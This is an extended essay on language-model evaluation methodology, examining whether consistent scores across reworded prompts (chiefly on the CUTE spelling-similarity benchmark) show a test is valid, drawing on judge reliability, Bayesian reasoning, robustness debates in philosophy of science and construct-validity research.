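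Jain and colleagues' judges had a harder task, though, because they had to assess feedback on students' programs without an answer key. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge had a key, and its marks agreed closely with the student markers' majority vote. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.92 overall. Leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the steadier scores, except perhaps on NarrativeQA, where κ was 0.67.

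Judges can also differ in which forms of an answer they accept. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 maths judgments per judge. Gemma 2 27B had a false-positive rate of 15%, GPT-4o had a false-negative rate of 10%, and every error involved units. An instruction like "Give only the number" could lower a model's score with a strict judge and leave it unchanged with a lenient one.

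A judge model may also depart from the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones and had judges mark replies against the new key. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the key. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem matters most for benchmarks with outdated or deliberately unusual answers.

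Using a judge may remove a test's sensitivity to wording, but the judge may be sensitive to the wording of its own instruction. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark they wrote partly in response to *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave 25 judges 880 items under two versions of the judging instruction, and repeated each version to measure ordinary variation. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement more than repeating it did. The difference was 5.7 points when judges decided whether a statement was true and 18.1 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5.

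Neither task involves marking against an answer key, and marking that way may be steadier. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gave judges reference answers and found that changing the judge's prompt hardly affected how well its marks correlated with people's. In a wording check, the judge's instruction should stay the same throughout, so its phrasing affects the level of the scores more than the differences between them.

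### A shared fault can make wordings agree

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge gets a perfect consistency score if it is wrong on every item in the same way under both instructions. In a wording check, a faulty scorer can likewise give both wordings the same wrong score, or it can create a difference between them.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its script limited replies to five tokens, but the provider of GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the script graded the error messages as answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because a few letters in those messages happened to match the answer key. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. An evaluator who had tried a dozen instructions under the old limit would have seen scores near zero for all of them, and could have concluded that the model knew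 nothing about security.

On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when the scoring program required the whole reply to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Reading a few raw replies would quickly expose a fault this severe, but a milder one is harder to notice. If the stricter rule had rejected a third of the right answers instead of nearly all of them, the score would have looked ordinary, and rewording the question would have left it about the same as long as the replies kept their form.

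Errors in the answer key have the same effect. Berriche and colleagues used an automated search to check 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and confirmed 238 errors in the key. A model that answers such a question correctly loses the point under every wording. A judge that sees only the key doesn't solve this, because it inherits any gaps in the reference answers, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes.

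CUTE also used the same scorer for all three of its phrases for spelling similarity. If the scorer's strict format rule rejected the same share of right answers under each phrase, the three scores would still have been very similar, but they would all have been too low.

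## What does agreement across wordings show?

Edman and colleagues asked CUTE's spelling question with three different phrases and got very similar scores. This answers one objection to their conclusion, that the models failed only because they didn't know the term "Levenshtein distance". It is tempting to go further and treat the matching scores as evidence that the models can't judge similarity in spelling. Written out in steps, that argument is:

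1. The wordings ask for the same task.
2. If the phrase were causing the low scores, another phrase would change them.
3. The scores did not change.
4. So the phrase is not causing the low scores.
5. So the low scores reflect the models' ability.

Edman and colleagues don't write out this argument, and their appendix stops well short of step 5. But anyone who takes a score to be sound because other wordings gave the same result is relying on some version of it.

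### Where the argument breaks down

Step 1 is well supported for CUTE, because its selection rules keep only triples for which all three phrases should have the same correct answer. Step 3 relies on the words "very similar", with no figures to support them.

Step 2 is less secure because it assumes that the new phrase doesn't share the old one's flaws and that nothing else is keeping the score low. Suppose a student knows no French and can't work out cube roots. A teacher asks for the cube root of 17,576, first in French and then in English, and the student gets it wrong both times. The unchanged mark doesn't show that the student understood the French.

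In the same way, a model that can't compare letters will score at chance whether or not it knows what "Levenshtein distance" means, so replacing the term won't change its score. Step 4 therefore claims slightly too much. Steps 1 to 3 imply that the phrase isn't the *only* thing keeping the scores down.

None of this is needed for Command-R+ and the two Llama 3 models. They did well on the original question, which they could hardly have done if they had misunderstood the term.

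Step 5 is the main unsupported inference because a low score can have causes other than the phrase and the models' ability.

### Four explanations of the same low score

A model might do badly on "Closer in Levenshtein distance to 'happy': glad or apply?" for at least four reasons. The evaluator's explanation is that the model can't compare spellings. The others are rival explanations.

| Explanation | What the model does | Likely score | Effect of asking for "closer in spelling" |
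|---|---|---|---|
| It can't compare spellings | Understands the question and guesses | About 50% | None |
| It doesn't know the term | Guesses, or falls back on meaning | 50% or lower | Score rises |
| It disregards the criterion | Picks the word related in meaning, whatever the question asks | Close to 0% | None |
| The scoring is faulty | Picks "apply", but in a form the scorer rejects | Depends on how many replies the scorer rejects | None |

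Of the four explanations, only ignorance of the term predicts that the score will change. The other three all predict what Edman and colleagues found, so that result can't help us choose between them.

CUTE's results on the meaning question help a little. They show that the scorer rejected at most 24% of nearly every model's replies to that question because of their format. If it rejected the same share on the spelling question, a model with perfect spelling would still score 76%. A scoring fault alone is therefore a poor explanation of scores near 50%, unless it affects the spelling question much more.

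The meaning question doesn't help rule out the third explanation, because a model that compares meanings regardless of the instruction would do very well on it.

### Putting numbers on the inference

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the check should change their opinion. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing similar scores if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

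| Explanation | Before the check | Chance of similar scores | Product | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't compare spellings | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Doesn't know the term | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Disregards the criterion | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Faulty scoring | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.66, and dividing each one by 0.66 gives the last column. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured any of them for CUTE, and a different evaluator would start from different ones. The probabilities in the third column are 0.9 instead of 1 because scores vary a little by chance, and 0.1 instead of 0 because a model that doesn't know the jargon might also misunderstand the plain phrase.

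The check works as intended, lowering the probability of ignorance of the term from 0.30 to 0.05. The probability of inability, the evaluator's conclusion, rises from 0.40 to 0.55, but the probability of faulty scoring rises by the same proportion, from 0.10 to 0.14. The three surviving explanations divide up the probability that ignorance of the term lost and remain in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so the check doesn't favor inability over the other two.

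Rewording can therefore raise the probability of inability only to 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57, even if it completely ruled out ignorance of the term. Suppose the evaluator tries another plain phrase, such as "looks more like", and gets the same score again. With the same chances as before, the probability of inability rises from 0.55 to 0.57. A tenth phrase would add practically nothing.

At this point, an hour of reading replies is more informative than testing more synonyms. Suppose people read the replies and award the same marks as the scorer. If that outcome has a probability of 0.95 under each of the first three explanations and 0.05 under faulty scoring, the probability of faulty scoring falls from 0.14 to below 0.01, and the probability of inability rises to 0.63.

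The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An evaluator who was 80% sure that the jargon was the cause, and divided the remaining 20% among the other explanations in the same 4 to 2 to 1 ratio, would still give the jargon explanation a probability of 31% after the check.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. A model can have two problems at once, like the student who knows neither French nor cube roots, and a table that included combinations would give a higher probability that the model doesn't know the term.

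### Why "spelling" tests more than "edit distance"

Nearly all the evidence from CUTE's three wordings comes from one of them, "closer in spelling". That phrase contains no technical term, so a model that failed only because of the jargon should improve with it.

"Edit distance" is jargon too. Texts that explain one term usually mention the other, so a model that doesn't know "Levenshtein distance" may well not know "edit distance" either. If such a model has a 0.7 chance of scoring similarly on both wordings, instead of 0.1, then similar scores lower the probability that the model doesn't know "Levenshtein distance" only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.25.

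The "edit distance" prompt does test something narrower, whether the name "Levenshtein" was the problem. A model might know the idea well under its more common name but have rarely seen the surname. That is worth checking, but the "closer in spelling" prompt also rules it out.

The number of wordings tried is a bad guide to the strength of a check. An evaluator who tried "edit distance", "string distance" and "minimum number of edits" would have more wordings but a weaker case than one who tried only "closer in spelling".

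The same reasoning applies to good scores, although the rival explanations differ. A CUTE candidate has to pass a threshold for similar spelling, so it tends to have about as many letters as the target, while the word related in meaning can be any length. A model that picked whichever word was closer in length to the target would probably beat chance under all three phrases without comparing a single letter. Agreement between high scores therefore can't rule out a shortcut in the items.

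### Independent lies

Scientists in other fields often rely on agreement between methods, and philosophers have argued for decades about when it counts as evidence. Much of the debate goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful mathematical description of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

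Levins's remedy is to study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. A model with two separate habitats and a model with a continuous range of environments both gave this result, and a simple genetic model gave a similar one. By contrast, he calls another theorem fragile. A standard equation for population growth implies that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, but adding a term for predators can reverse the result.

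William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements, experiments and perception in a 1981 essay, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprint in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. He explains its appeal with a short calculation. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of misleading, and they mislead independently of each other, then the probability that all of them do is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

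With three methods that each have a 30% chance of misleading, that is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

The calculation requires independence, and tests of different wordings are far from independent because they share the model, the items, the answer key, the answer format and the scorer. If there is a 10% chance that the scorer is faulty, that chance is still 10% after testing three wordings, not 0.1%, because the same scorer marks all three.

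Wimsatt describes a case in which this sort of dependence misled a whole field. Group selection is the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s, biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found a strong effect, sometimes strong enough to overcome individual selection in the opposite direction.

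Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Every model had at least three, and five models had all five. One was that a single gene controls the trait, and another was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they produce new groups. Each of the five assumptions made group selection look weaker than it was. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against the idea can't be the whole reason for the agreement. Wimsatt blames simplifying habits that the modellers shared.

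Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of a woman who steps on several scales from different manufacturers and reads 300 pounds on all of them. She should believe the reading, since different faults would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong number. The argument works only if there is no reason to suspect that the scales share a fault. A wording check is more like stepping on one scale three times, with the display set to pounds, then stones, then kilograms. That would reveal a mistake in reading stones, but not a worn spring, because the spring would affect all three readings.

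### Powdered rock and more pollen

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, used the point about independence to object to the whole method. Levins requires his models to share a biological assumption, so they cannot be independent. If that assumption is wrong, every model can be wrong too, so their agreement does not confirm it. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes Orzack and Sober's verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

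The objection applies well to wording checks. The prompts all rely on the assumption that the test works, so no amount of agreement between them can confirm it.

A strict demand for independence, though, would also rule out some of the best evidence in science. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), agrees that the methods usually aren't independent but argues that they needn't be. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, and guessed that the motion was peculiar to that one plant, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical. He then found that other plants' pollen moved in the same way. Other possible causes were a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but Brown ruled these out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals,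 including a fragment of the Sphinx.

These experiments had nearly everything in common, so a hidden fault in the set-up could have affected all of them. They were still informative because each one changed something a rival explanation depended on. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the best explanation left was Einstein's, that invisible molecules in the liquid were knocking the particles around.

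On Schupbach's account, a new variation counts when the result is likely to persist if the favoured explanation is true, but likely to disappear if a rival that hasn't been ruled out is true. How different the two methods look overall doesn't matter.

A prompt that differs from the original by one phrase can be good evidence if the change removes a suspected cause of low scores. For example, replacing "closer in Levenshtein distance" with "closer in spelling" tests whether jargon is the problem. If scores stay similar, that favors the explanation that the model can't compare spellings. For each variation, the strength of this evidence is the probability of similar scores if the model can't compare spellings, divided by their probability if the rival explanation is true.

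| Variation | Against "doesn't know the term" | Against "disregards the criterion" | Against "faulty scoring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closer in edit distance" | 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Closer in spelling" | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| People mark the replies again | 1 | 1 | 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 |

A ratio of 1 means that the variation can't tell the two explanations apart. The figures are the same invented ones as before.

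Schupbach also notes that each additional kind of pollen adds less to the case than the one before. The same is true of forty automatic paraphrases that all keep the term "Levenshtein distance". Together they are good evidence that the wording around the term doesn't matter.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account suits experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most agreement between mathematical models. A fact about real diseases, for instance, doesn't by itself explain what happens inside an epidemic simulation. This objection doesn't apply to wording checks, because they are experiments, and every run produces new data about the model under test.

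Harris's paper makes another point that does apply here. A person's weight explains the reading on a scale only together with the fact that the scale works. Similarly, "the models can't compare spellings" only partly explains CUTE's scores. A full explanation also requires that the models were trying to answer the question and that the scorer marked their answers correctly. A wording check tests one part of that requirement, whether the phrasing interfered with the models' answers.

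### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have spent a century building tests for things that nobody can measure directly, and they distinguish a test's reliability from its validity. A test is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall in between. Giving people the same test twice is at the reliability end, and comparing scores on two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity, because the questions differ.

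Data on schoolchildren from 1934 show how much the two can differ. The children rated each other on eight traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Campbell and Fiske give the correlations for the four most valid traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Classmates' ratings, reliability | Classmates' ratings against the word-association test |
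|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The classmates' ratings were consistent but hardly agreed with the word-association test. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities, so classmates may have been rating how much they liked someone. The word-association test's own reliabilities were only 0.28 to 0.42, which explains some of the disagreement.

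Campbell and Fiske conclude that every test measures a mixture of the trait and the method, so a researcher has to vary both to separate them. CUTE's main design already varies the trait, since it asks about spelling and meaning in the same format. The wording check varies the method, but only slightly. The table places this check on Campbell and Fiske's scale, with each row further from pure reliability than the one above.

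| Second measurement of spelling similarity | What it still shares with the original |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | Everything, apart from random variation |
| "Closer in edit distance" | Items, answer key, format, scorer and jargon |
| "Closer in spelling" | Items, answer key, format and scorer |
| New word triples, with written answers that people mark | The choice between two words |
| Another task, such as sorting ten words by how much they look like "happy" | Little beyond the skill itself |

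Comparing near-synonymous prompts is therefore mostly a test of reliability. Agreement between them shows that the measurement repeats when the wording changes. This agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that someone seriously suspected the wording of distorting the scores.

Evidence from further down the table would be more useful to evaluators. CUTE's other letter tasks provide some, and it complicates Edman and colleagues' conclusion. Command-R+ was one of the few models that did well on the spelling-similarity question, but it also had the widest gap on insertion, scoring 72.8 points lower when adding letters to words than when adding words to sentences. It therefore can't have got more than about 27% of the letter insertions right. Either it can judge similar spelling without being able to edit spelling, or one of the two tasks also measures something else. Rewording the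 similarity question would not have raised this issue.

Writers on language-model benchmarks have recently adopted the psychologists' term for this kind of validity, construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, and breaks it into parts. Convergent validity means that a test's results correlate with those of tests for similar things, and discriminant validity means that they don't correlate with those of tests for different things. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon. A wording check can't test content validity. For example, CUTE's similarity questions use only easy, clear-cut triples, which would be just as easy however the questions were worded.

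*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the convergence test to mathematical reasoning. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure that ability, models' scores on them should converge to some degree, despite each benchmark's own errors. These benchmarks have different problems and makers, so they differ far more than two prompts that differ only by a synonym.

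Failing a wording check can weaken a claim that a benchmark is valid. *Brittlebench* argues that benchmark creators often don't check whether arbitrary features of the format distort what the test measures. If a score changes by twenty points when the wording changes but the task doesn't, the test is partly measuring the wording. Passing a wording check is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

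### When the scores disagree

Suppose "closer in spelling" had raised CUTE's scores to 80%. With the same illustrative numbers, the chances of a change are now 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probability that the models didn't know the term rises from 0.30 to 0.79. We would learn more from the scores for all three phrases. Low scores for both technical terms and a high score for the plain one would point to jargon in particular, and it is hard to think of a scoring fault that would produce the same pattern.

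Disagreement between wordings can identify a cause if the evaluator chose the wordings with that cause in mind. Deciding which score is right is harder.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all should take a good score under one wording seriously, even if four other wordings gave poor scores. A model can't reach 80% on a thousand two-option items by guessing, but it can score poorly for many reasons besides being unable to do the task.

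A higher score isn't automatically more accurate. The higher-scoring wording may contain extra information, as when Bodner's one-line descriptions of the software tools raised accuracy by 25 points. It may set an easier task that has the same answer key. It may also score higher by chance. A model that guesses on 100 two-option items averages 50%, but its best score over 40 wordings would average about 61%.

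Averaging the scores or going with the majority of wordings doesn't settle the matter either. The average depends on which wordings the evaluator included. In the test of exact word counts by Zhan and colleagues, an evaluator who had mostly used wordings with the phrase "exactly N words" would have reported a much higher average for the same models.

According to *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt, such as a typo or a paraphrase, also alters the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The ranking from the benchmark's original wording isn't necessarily the true one.

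Campbell and Fiske point out that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the tester's purpose, so evaluators have to decide what they want a benchmark to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in a questionnaire about politics, but it is what a researcher studying agreeable people wants to measure. In a test of prompt wording, Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the right length far more often when asked for "exactly N words" than when told to "use no word count except N". If evaluators want to know whether the model can count words as it writes, the score under the plain instruction is the better measure, because the other score also depends on how well the model handles odd phrasing. If they want to know how the model handles whatever users type, they need both scores, because handling odd phrasing is part of that ability.

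## How can wordings agree when the model is not using the instruction?

A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answers however the evaluator words it, so its scores match across wordings, just as they would if it had understood every version. Testing more synonyms can't distinguish these cases. To do that, the evaluator can use a control prompt, which alters something that should change the answers if the model is using the instruction, and check whether they change.

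Ignoring the instruction is easier than it sounds, because a benchmark prompt contains a lot besides the instruction.

### Worked examples can give the task away

The prompts that Edman and colleagues released for CUTE's spelling-out task put the same four worked examples before every item, and each example repeats the wording of the question. "Spell out the word" appears six times per prompt, once in the opening line, once in each example and once in the question. If the similarity prompts have the same layout, an evaluator who wants to replace "Levenshtein distance" has to do so in several places.

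The examples may also make the term unnecessary. Suppose one shows "happy", "glad" and "apply" with the answer "apply", and the next shows "stone", "rock" and "store" with the answer "store". A person who had never heard of Levenshtein would soon work out that the answer is the word spelled more like the first. A model that did the same would score well with "Levenshtein distance", "edit distance", "closer in spelling" or a nonsense phrase. Command-R+ and the two Llama 3 models did well on this question, but they may have worked out the task from the examples without knowing the term.

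It is less clear that models learn from examples in this way. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts usually contained 16 worked examples, which the researchers altered to find out which features mattered.

| Change to the worked examples | Effect on the score |
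|---|---|
| Random answers in place of the correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random sentences in place of real questions | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the real answer options | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the answer directly |
| Questions without answers, or answers without questions | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

Giving the examples random answers lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did much better than with no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show what the questions and answers look like, while the rule connecting them comes from the model's training.

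In CUTE, the examples in the spelling and meaning prompts all show three words followed by one of them. The two sets of examples differ only in which word is the answer, and that was the feature the models used least. A model like these would learn the format from the examples but would have to choose between "glad" and "apply" on some other basis.

I would not lean on this too heavily.

The result may not carry over to CUTE, though. The models are old, and there are exceptions to the averages, such as one model's loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, in which reversing the answers in the examples, instead of randomising them, lowered classification scores substantially. Min's group expects correct answers to matter more in synthetic tasks with limited inputs, and CUTE's items are synthetic.

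There is also evidence that examples and instructions work through partly separate mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, mostly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They presented each task with either solved examples or a short instruction, and looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones.

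To find the important heads, the team recorded each head's average output while the model did the task. They then inserted that output into a run whose prompt gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The 20 most influential heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

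The team also added up the outputs of the influential heads and inserted the sum into a run that contained only the question. With the instruction heads, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Inserting the sums from both lists usually worked better, though for some models inserting the same sum twice did about as well. Davidson and colleagues note that their method didn't find a common representation of a task, but that this doesn't prove the model has none.

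If the model processes examples and instructions separately, it could miss the meaning of a phrase in the instruction and still learn the task from the examples. Rewording the instruction would then leave the score unchanged.

### Irrelevant instructions that work as well as good ones

A model can also respond to an instruction without using its meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds.

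| Kind of template | Example of the text placed around the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

Most of the models trained on 4 to 256 solved examples written with one of these templates, while GPT-3 got 16 examples in its prompt. The irrelevant templates worked about as well as the instructive ones for every model and number of examples. Null templates generally did far worse. The models apparently benefited from some words around the sentences, but it hardly mattered whether those words described the task.

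T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on instructions for many other tasks, scored 78% without examples both when the template gave a proper instruction and when it asked whether the first sentence was grammatically correct. Professionals wrote the test sentences and all of them are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have said yes every time and scored only 52.7%.

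Comparing good instructions with each other could not have revealed this, but the grammar question did because following it leads to different answers. T0++ had not been trained on this task, so it can't have been repeating a memorised routine, but a pair of sentences and a yes-or-no question may be enough for a model to infer what an evaluator wants.

Webson and Pavlick consider two other explanations for their results. A model might understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out, or it might have the skill but not comply. They think non-compliance can't fully explain the results, since models that ignored the templates entirely would have done equally well with all five kinds. To limit the role of missing skill, they rely mostly on models that had seen enough examples to do the task reasonably well.

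Their models are now five years old, and T0++ was already an exception, the only one that did significantly better with good instructions than with every other kind when given no examples. Current models clearly use at least some instructions. In the test of exact word counts by Zhan and colleagues, the required length appears only in the instruction, and Claude Opus 4.8 met it 82% of the time when the instruction was plain. A model may still fail to use a particular technical term in a crowded prompt, so an evaluator has to test for that.

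### Falling back on the related word

If the instruction and the examples don't settle the choice between "glad" and "apply", a model will probably choose "glad". Language models learn by predicting words from their context, and related words turn up in the same contexts.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews some of the evidence. One experiment put "airplane" before the sentence "I want to become a ___", which made the model BERT more likely to fill the gap with "pilot". Another study compared how similar each word was to its context with GPT-3's surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. The correlation was −0.61 when similarity was measured with fastText, so words that resembled their context tended to have lower surprisal.

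Edman and colleagues also used FastText to choose the related word in each CUTE item, so the wrong answer to the spelling question scores high on a measure known to correlate with language models' predictions. The correlation doesn't prove that similarity drives those predictions, but it makes "glad" a plausible default.

Models have other defaults too. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), a model had to say which language a word belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, and when it was wrong it often named the language of the surrounding text. Some models may just pick the first option. If the correct answer comes first in half the items, such a model scores 50% under every wording.

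### Adding up the two scores

CUTE allows a simple test for the related-word default, because every item has one word that looks like the target and one that is related to it. If a model picks the same word whichever question it gets, it is right on one question exactly when it is wrong on the other:

spelling accuracy = 1 − meaning accuracy

A model that scores 85% on the meaning question would score about 15% on the spelling question. The two scores would add up to 100%, or slightly less if some replies are badly formed, because those count as wrong on both.

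The test works best if both questions use the same triples of words, and three things suggest they do. The paper's thresholds require each candidate to be close to the target on one measure and far on the other, so any triple that suits one question also suits the other. Its printed example uses the same three words for both. Edman and colleagues also released 1,000 items for each question, a count the paper doesn't give. With that many items, the narrower range for guessing, 47% to 53%, applies here.

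Equal numbers don't prove that the triples match, but comparing the two files row by row would show whether they do. The prediction doesn't depend much on this. If the spelling items were different triples built by the same rules, a model that chose the related word at the same rate would still score within about three points of 15%.

Every model except Aya-8B scored 76% to 93% on the meaning question, so these models would have scored 7% to 24% on spelling if they had ignored the criterion altogether. Edman and colleagues describe most models' spelling scores as near or below chance, and a model near 50% can't have picked the related word every time.

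It could have done so some of the time. Let *d* be the share of items on which a model falls back on its answer to the meaning question, and suppose that it guesses on the rest. If its meaning accuracy is 85%, its spelling accuracy is

0.15*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*) = 0.5 − 0.35*d*

A score of 40% would then mean that the model used the default on about 29% of items, unless badly formed replies had lowered the score.

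A score of exactly 50% is harder to interpret because falling back on meaning and successfully comparing letters move the score in opposite directions. The evaluator can tell the two apart by counting how often the model picks the same word for both questions. The table assumes 85% on meaning in every row.

| What the model does on the spelling question | Spelling score (%) | Sum of the two scores (%) | Same word for both questions (%) |
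|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its answer to the meaning question | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Always guesses | 50 | 135 | 50 |
| Always compares the letters correctly | 100 | 185 | 15 |
| Repeats the meaning answer on 50% of items, compares letters on 35%, guesses on 15% | 50 | 135 | 63 |

The guessing model and the mixed one have the same score, and rewording the question might not reveal the difference, since both could stay at 50% under every wording. But on 1,000 shared items, 63% is well outside the range that guessing would produce. This count can be made from the replies that the team published with the benchmark.

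Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models pass the test comfortably. A model that gives the same answers to both questions can't score high on both, so these models must have been using something that differs between the two prompts. That could be the phrase or the answers in the worked examples, and the scores don't show which.

### Defining a term without being able to use it

An evaluator who worries about the term "Levenshtein distance" might ask the model to define it, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a correct definition rules out the term as a problem.

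They argue that an exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, the same questions may be a poor test of their understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

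The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40% of tasks that involved editing one. On classification tasks, they misjudged whether something was an example about 27.5% of the time, reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing counts as 1.

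GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

In another experiment, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. On the same kind of scale, the average inconsistency was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o was the least consistent, at 0.64. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

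Mancoridis and colleagues report no scores for people on these tasks. They rely on examples of mistakes they think someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, so some of the failures may reflect hard tasks. The gap between 94% and 60% is still large. For wording checks, whatever the exact gap, a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can do what the term describes.

A model with this problem could recite the definition of Levenshtein distance and still choose "glad". Putting the definition in the prompt wouldn't help much because the model already knew it, so its scores would be the same with the term, the definition and the everyday phrase. To find the fault, an evaluator can break the task into steps, first asking for the number of edits between two words written out letter by letter, then between two ordinary words, and finally asking the original question. The step at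 which the model starts failing is a better clue than any further paraphrase.

### Scores with no room to move

A badly chosen phrase may not lower a model's score if the model would fail the items anyway. Suppose an obscure phrase makes a model guess on 40% of the items it would otherwise attempt, and a plain phrase never does. The difference in score between the two phrases depends on how well the model answers when it understands the question.

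| Accuracy when the model understands the question (%) | Score with the obscure phrase (%) | Score with the plain phrase (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 53 | 55 | 2 |
| 70 | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| 90 | 74 | 90 | 16 |

In every row, the phrase makes the model guess on 40% of items. At the bottom of the range, this changes the score by only two points, which is well within what chance produces on 1,000 items, so the harm is undetectable. This is called a floor effect. Most of CUTE's models were at or near the floor on the spelling question, where the effect of a wording is hardest to detect.

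Rescaling scores can also create a floor. Wang and colleagues rescaled CUTE's containment scores with the formula max(0, 2*a* − 1), where *a* is accuracy, which turns 15%, 35% and 50% all into 0. Two wordings could therefore differ by 35 points and appear to agree. The formula would also erase the pattern that the one-minus test is meant to detect. *StochasTok* (2025), another study of models' knowledge of their tokens, also plots CUTE scores with guessing at zero. Rescaling is harmless if the evaluator keeps negative values, so that 15% becomes −70%.

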